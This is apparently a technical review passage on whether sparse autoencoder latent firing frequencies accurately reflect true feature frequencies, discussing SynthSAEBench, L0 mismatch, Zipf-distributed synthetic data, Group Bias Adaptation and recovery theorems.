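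This is a hard test because 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions are so crowded that a typical feature has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.35. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports, from theory and simulations, that SAEs recover all features only when the features are extremely sparse. A larger, less crowded data set is a fairer comparison with language models.

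### SynthSAEBench

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench*, a data set whose feature frequencies are known in advance. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's closest neighbour typically has a similarity of about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would be about this crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The standard version has four main ingredients:

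- **Frequencies.** The firing probabilities follow a power law with a rank exponent of 0.5, rescaled to run from 40% down to 0.05%.
- **Strengths.** A feature's average strength falls from 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest, with random variation around it.
- **Correlations.** Each sample starts with one normally distributed number per feature. These numbers are correlated, and a feature fires when its number exceeds a threshold that gives the intended frequency.
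- **Hierarchy.** Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. A child can fire only with its parent, siblings never fire together, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger.

In the hierarchy, a child feature can fire only when its parent does, which would lower the child's frequency without a correction. Suppose a child should fire in 1% of samples and its parent fires in 10%. If the generator drew the child independently with a probability of 1%, the child would fire in only 0.1% of samples. The generator therefore draws it with a probability of 10%, and corrects further for siblings. These corrections are approximate, so a researcher comparing learned and true frequencies should count how often the features actually fire.

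Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples each. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time to fit the remaining error. An average sample contains 34 features, and they varied the SAEs' L0 from 15 to 45.

They matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent's firing predicted that feature. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1 score, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were in between and close to each other. Logistic-regression probes, which learn from the true labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information.

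An F1 score also limits how wrong a frequency can be. Because p = qR/P, and neither recall R nor precision P can exceed 1, an F1 score of F means

F/(2 − F) ≤ p/q ≤ (2 − F)/F

A latent with the average score of 0.88 fires between 0.79 and 1.27 times as often as its feature occurs. This error of at most 0.1 orders of magnitude would hardly be visible in a histogram. Latents that score well below the average could be much further off. As with the first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so latents fired more often.

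The average also does not cover features without a latent of their own. These are at least three-quarters of the total, since there are 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report SAE scores by feature frequency, so it is unclear whether the features without latents are the rarest.

The results on dead latents are more relevant to the rare end of the histogram. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had latents that fired so rarely that a test on a million samples counted them as dead. Even a feature at the intended minimum frequency of 0.05% would occur about 500 times in that test, so these latents were not accurate detectors of rare features. This is good evidence that training can create ultra-rare latents even when the data contains no features that rare, although an L0 of 15 is less than half the true number of active features.

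### What happens when L0 is wrong?

*Sparse but Wrong*, by the same two researchers, examines that mismatch in smaller data sets with perpendicular features. In the first, five features each occur in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. One of them, the shared feature, tends to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution but moved away from it, adding part of the shared feature's direction to the latents for the other four. When the correlations were negative, it subtracted part of that direction instead.

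In a second data set, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, training an SAE with an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, particularly those for frequent features. An L0 of 18 also produced latents that mixed features, but many others were correct. The training loss causes this because incorrect latents can reconstruct the data better than correct ones. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions.

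A two-feature example shows what mixing does to the frequencies. Suppose A occurs in 20% of samples, B in 10%, and both together in 8%. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. If only one latent may fire per sample, correct latents lose one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.08. Now tilt B's latent towards A by an angle θ. The error becomes

0.08(1 − sin 2θ) + 0.02 sin²θ

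The first term comes from samples with both features and the second from samples with B alone. The error is smallest, at 0.009, when the angle is about 41 degrees.

| Case | A's latent fires in | B's latent fires in | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 20% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Tilted latent, at most one firing per sample | 12% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Same weights, both latents may fire | 20% | 22% | 0.42 |

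A latent can have the right frequency and the wrong direction, or the reverse. In the second row, the tilted latent has exactly B's frequency even though it points almost halfway towards A, while the latent for A has the right direction but loses 40% of its firings. In the third row, the tilted latent also responds weakly to A alone, so it fires more than twice as often as B occurs.

How far this applies to published SAEs depends on the true L0 of language models, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it by finding the L0 at which decoder columns overlap least. That L0 matched the true value in their artificial data, and in Gemma 2 2B it coincided with the best results at detecting known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, latents for frequent features may fire less often than those features occur, as A's latent does in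 the second row.

### Do unequal frequencies make recovery easier or harder?

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) compared features with equal frequencies to features whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. They used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active per sample, and scored recovery by the average correlation between true and learned values after matching. The effect of the Zipf distribution depended on what the network had to learn.

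| What the researchers supply | Score with equal frequencies | Score with Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| The true feature values, as training targets | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| The true directions | about 0.75 | about 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

The first row gives the score for an encoder with an additional hidden layer (an MLP), which did better than the standard SAE encoder. The other rows give approximate scores across several methods. The rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is weak evidence about ordinary SAEs, because an SAE trained on a language model is given neither the feature values nor the directions. The Zipf distribution made recovery worse in the case that resembles real SAE training.

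A likely reason is that an encoder trained on the right answers can learn which features are usually present, while a dictionary learned from scratch sees few examples of the rare ones. But the experiment is very small. With three of 16 features active at a time, even the rarest occurs in more than 5% of samples. The researchers also made frequent features stronger, so frequency alone may not explain the difference.

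O'Neill and colleagues also prove that learning the right directions is not enough for perfectly accurate firing. When there are more features than dimensions, the encoder's pre-activations cannot all be independent, so no choice of weights gives the right values for every sparse combination of features. The proof covers all possible combinations, including unlikely ones, and does not establish how large the error is on typical data.

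### Setting the frequencies during training

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) control firing frequencies directly. They argue that a latent can learn a feature's direction only if it fires mainly on samples that contain the feature. If it fires on everything, it learns a mixture, and if it almost never fires, it receives too little training signal.

Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into equal groups and gives each group a target frequency. The first target might be 10%, and each later one is half the one before. An ordinary optimiser trains the weights on reconstruction error alone. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts each latent's encoder bias aᵢ:

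- If the latent fires more often than its group's target, lower aᵢ by a small fraction of the latent's highest recent pre-activation, but never below −1.
- If it fires in fewer than one in a million samples, raise aᵢ by a small fraction of the group's average highest pre-activation, but never above 0.
- Otherwise, leave aᵢ unchanged.

The target therefore works more like an upper limit on how often a latent fires. A latent in the 10% group could fire in only 0.001% of samples, and the rule would not change its bias. Some latents can also stay above the target because aᵢ has a lower limit. Chen and colleagues observed several of these in an SAE on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

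They prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature under certain conditions. Each activation must be a sparse sum of features with non-negative strengths, the encoder and decoder must share their weights, and the dictionary must be wide enough that some latents start out well placed to learn each feature. Recovering every feature requires at least as many latents as features, and it is possible that no SAE on a language model has that many.

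The theorem is about directions, so it doesn't establish that the latents' final frequencies equal the features' frequencies. The histogram from such an SAE would partly reflect the chosen targets. If every latent fired exactly at its target, the histogram would be flat on a logarithmic axis, whatever the features' frequencies were. Under Zipf's law, the histogram would instead show the number of latents doubling each time the frequency halves.

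### What a narrow dictionary leaves out

Suppose the data contain M perpendicular features, the SAE has only m latents, and one latent reconstructs one feature perfectly. Leaving out feature i then adds

qᵢ × (average of cᵢ² when the feature is present)

to the mean squared error. The best dictionary keeps the m features for which this product is largest, so a strong rare feature can displace a weaker common one.

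In *SynthSAEBench*, average strength varies too little to affect the order much, since the squared averages differ by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 800 for the frequencies. By this argument, an SAE with 4,096 latents should keep roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, and its histogram should end near the frequency of the last one. Someone who saw only the histogram might mistake that endpoint for the frequency of the rarest feature, but the endpoint depends on the number of latents, m.

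Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more general result for features that overlap. Rank the features by frequency and let T(m) be the sum of all frequencies after rank m. A dictionary with a loss within a constant factor of the best possible recovers feature i if

qᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or on the total number of features. Recovery here includes firing on almost the right samples, once the researcher picks the best threshold for the latent. The theorem assumes a fixed number of active features per sample, an SAE with the same limit, and features that each sometimes occur without any given other one.

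The guarantee is weak for heavy-tailed frequencies. With a rank exponent of 1.5, the number of features it covers grows only as the cube root of the width m, so doubling that number requires eight times the width. With an exponent of 1 and ten times as many features as latents, T(m) is about 2.3 times the frequency of the most common feature, so the guarantee may not cover even that feature. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover many more features than the theorem guarantees.

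### Where correlations break the argument

If two features always occur together, no SAE can tell them apart from the data. Even a partial correlation can change which features the best dictionary keeps. Suppose A and B each occur in 1% of samples and together in 0.9%, while C occurs separately in 0.15%. All three features have strength 1, and the SAE has two latents.

| Dictionary | Mean squared error | Latent frequencies |
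|---|---|---|
| One latent for A, one for B | 0.0015 | 1% and 1% |
| One latent halfway between A and B, one for C | 0.0010 | 1.1% and 0.15% |

The second dictionary is better, even though C is by far the rarest feature. The second dictionary's histogram shows a latent at 1.1%, the frequency of "A or B" rather than of either feature individually. If A and B were independent, the first dictionary would be much better.

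Peng and colleagues extend their theorem to one kind of correlation, in which a parent feature is present whenever either of its two child features is. A wide enough dictionary still has latents that fire on nearly the right samples for all three features, but the latents' decoder directions may differ from the features' true directions.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder columns in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every wider SAE, the widest of which had 131,072 latents. The more frequent latents were more likely to persist. The wider SAEs had about as many broad latents as the narrower ones, plus a longer tail of narrow latents. This fits the idea that a wider dictionary mainly extends the histogram to the left, toward lower frequencies. But in the main experiment, k also rose from 32 to 128 as the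 SAEs got wider, and a higher k can help keep broad latents active.

In one feature hierarchy, recovery depended on k. In an SAE with 512 latents, a latent for inputs beginning with "a" fired on 96% of those beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the equivalent latent fired on 24% of them, because a separate "ab" latent fired instead. Recovery of the "a" feature improved again in the widest SAEs. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the same k as the widest ones, so too low a k seems to have caused the lost firings.

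### Can Zipf-distributed test data support claims about real models?

Artificial data with Zipf frequencies, as in *SynthSAEBench*, can show what an SAE would do if a model's features followed Zipf's law, but not whether the features follow it. A similar limit applies to the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who chose unequal frequencies to resemble the long-tailed activations of published SAEs.

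Distributions called "Zipf" can also differ considerably. O'Neill and colleagues used an exponent of 1, while the *SynthSAEBench* default is 0.5. Frequencies in a pure power law with an exponent of 0.5 vary only 128-fold over 16,384 ranks, so rescaling them to an 800-fold range must also have changed the distribution's shape. Even an 800-fold range is less than three orders of magnitude, whereas histograms from language models span about six.

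Failures on artificial data are more informative than successes, because a success might depend on the simplified data. If an SAE misses rare features or creates ultra-rare latents when every feature is a fixed direction, there is little reason to trust the rare end of its histogram on a language model, where features may be more complicated.

A better test would vary the true distribution and check whether the SAE's histogram changes with it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) already generates data with four Zipf exponents while leaving the feature directions unchanged. Adding log-normal frequencies with the same mean would show whether SAE histograms differ between the two shapes that researchers have reported for language models.

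In the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, every feature has a frequency of 0.625%, so the true histogram is a single spike. The TopK SAE recovered nearly every feature, so its histogram should look similar. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, and nobody has published their histograms. If those histograms were broad, the spread would have to come from training rather than from differences in feature frequency.
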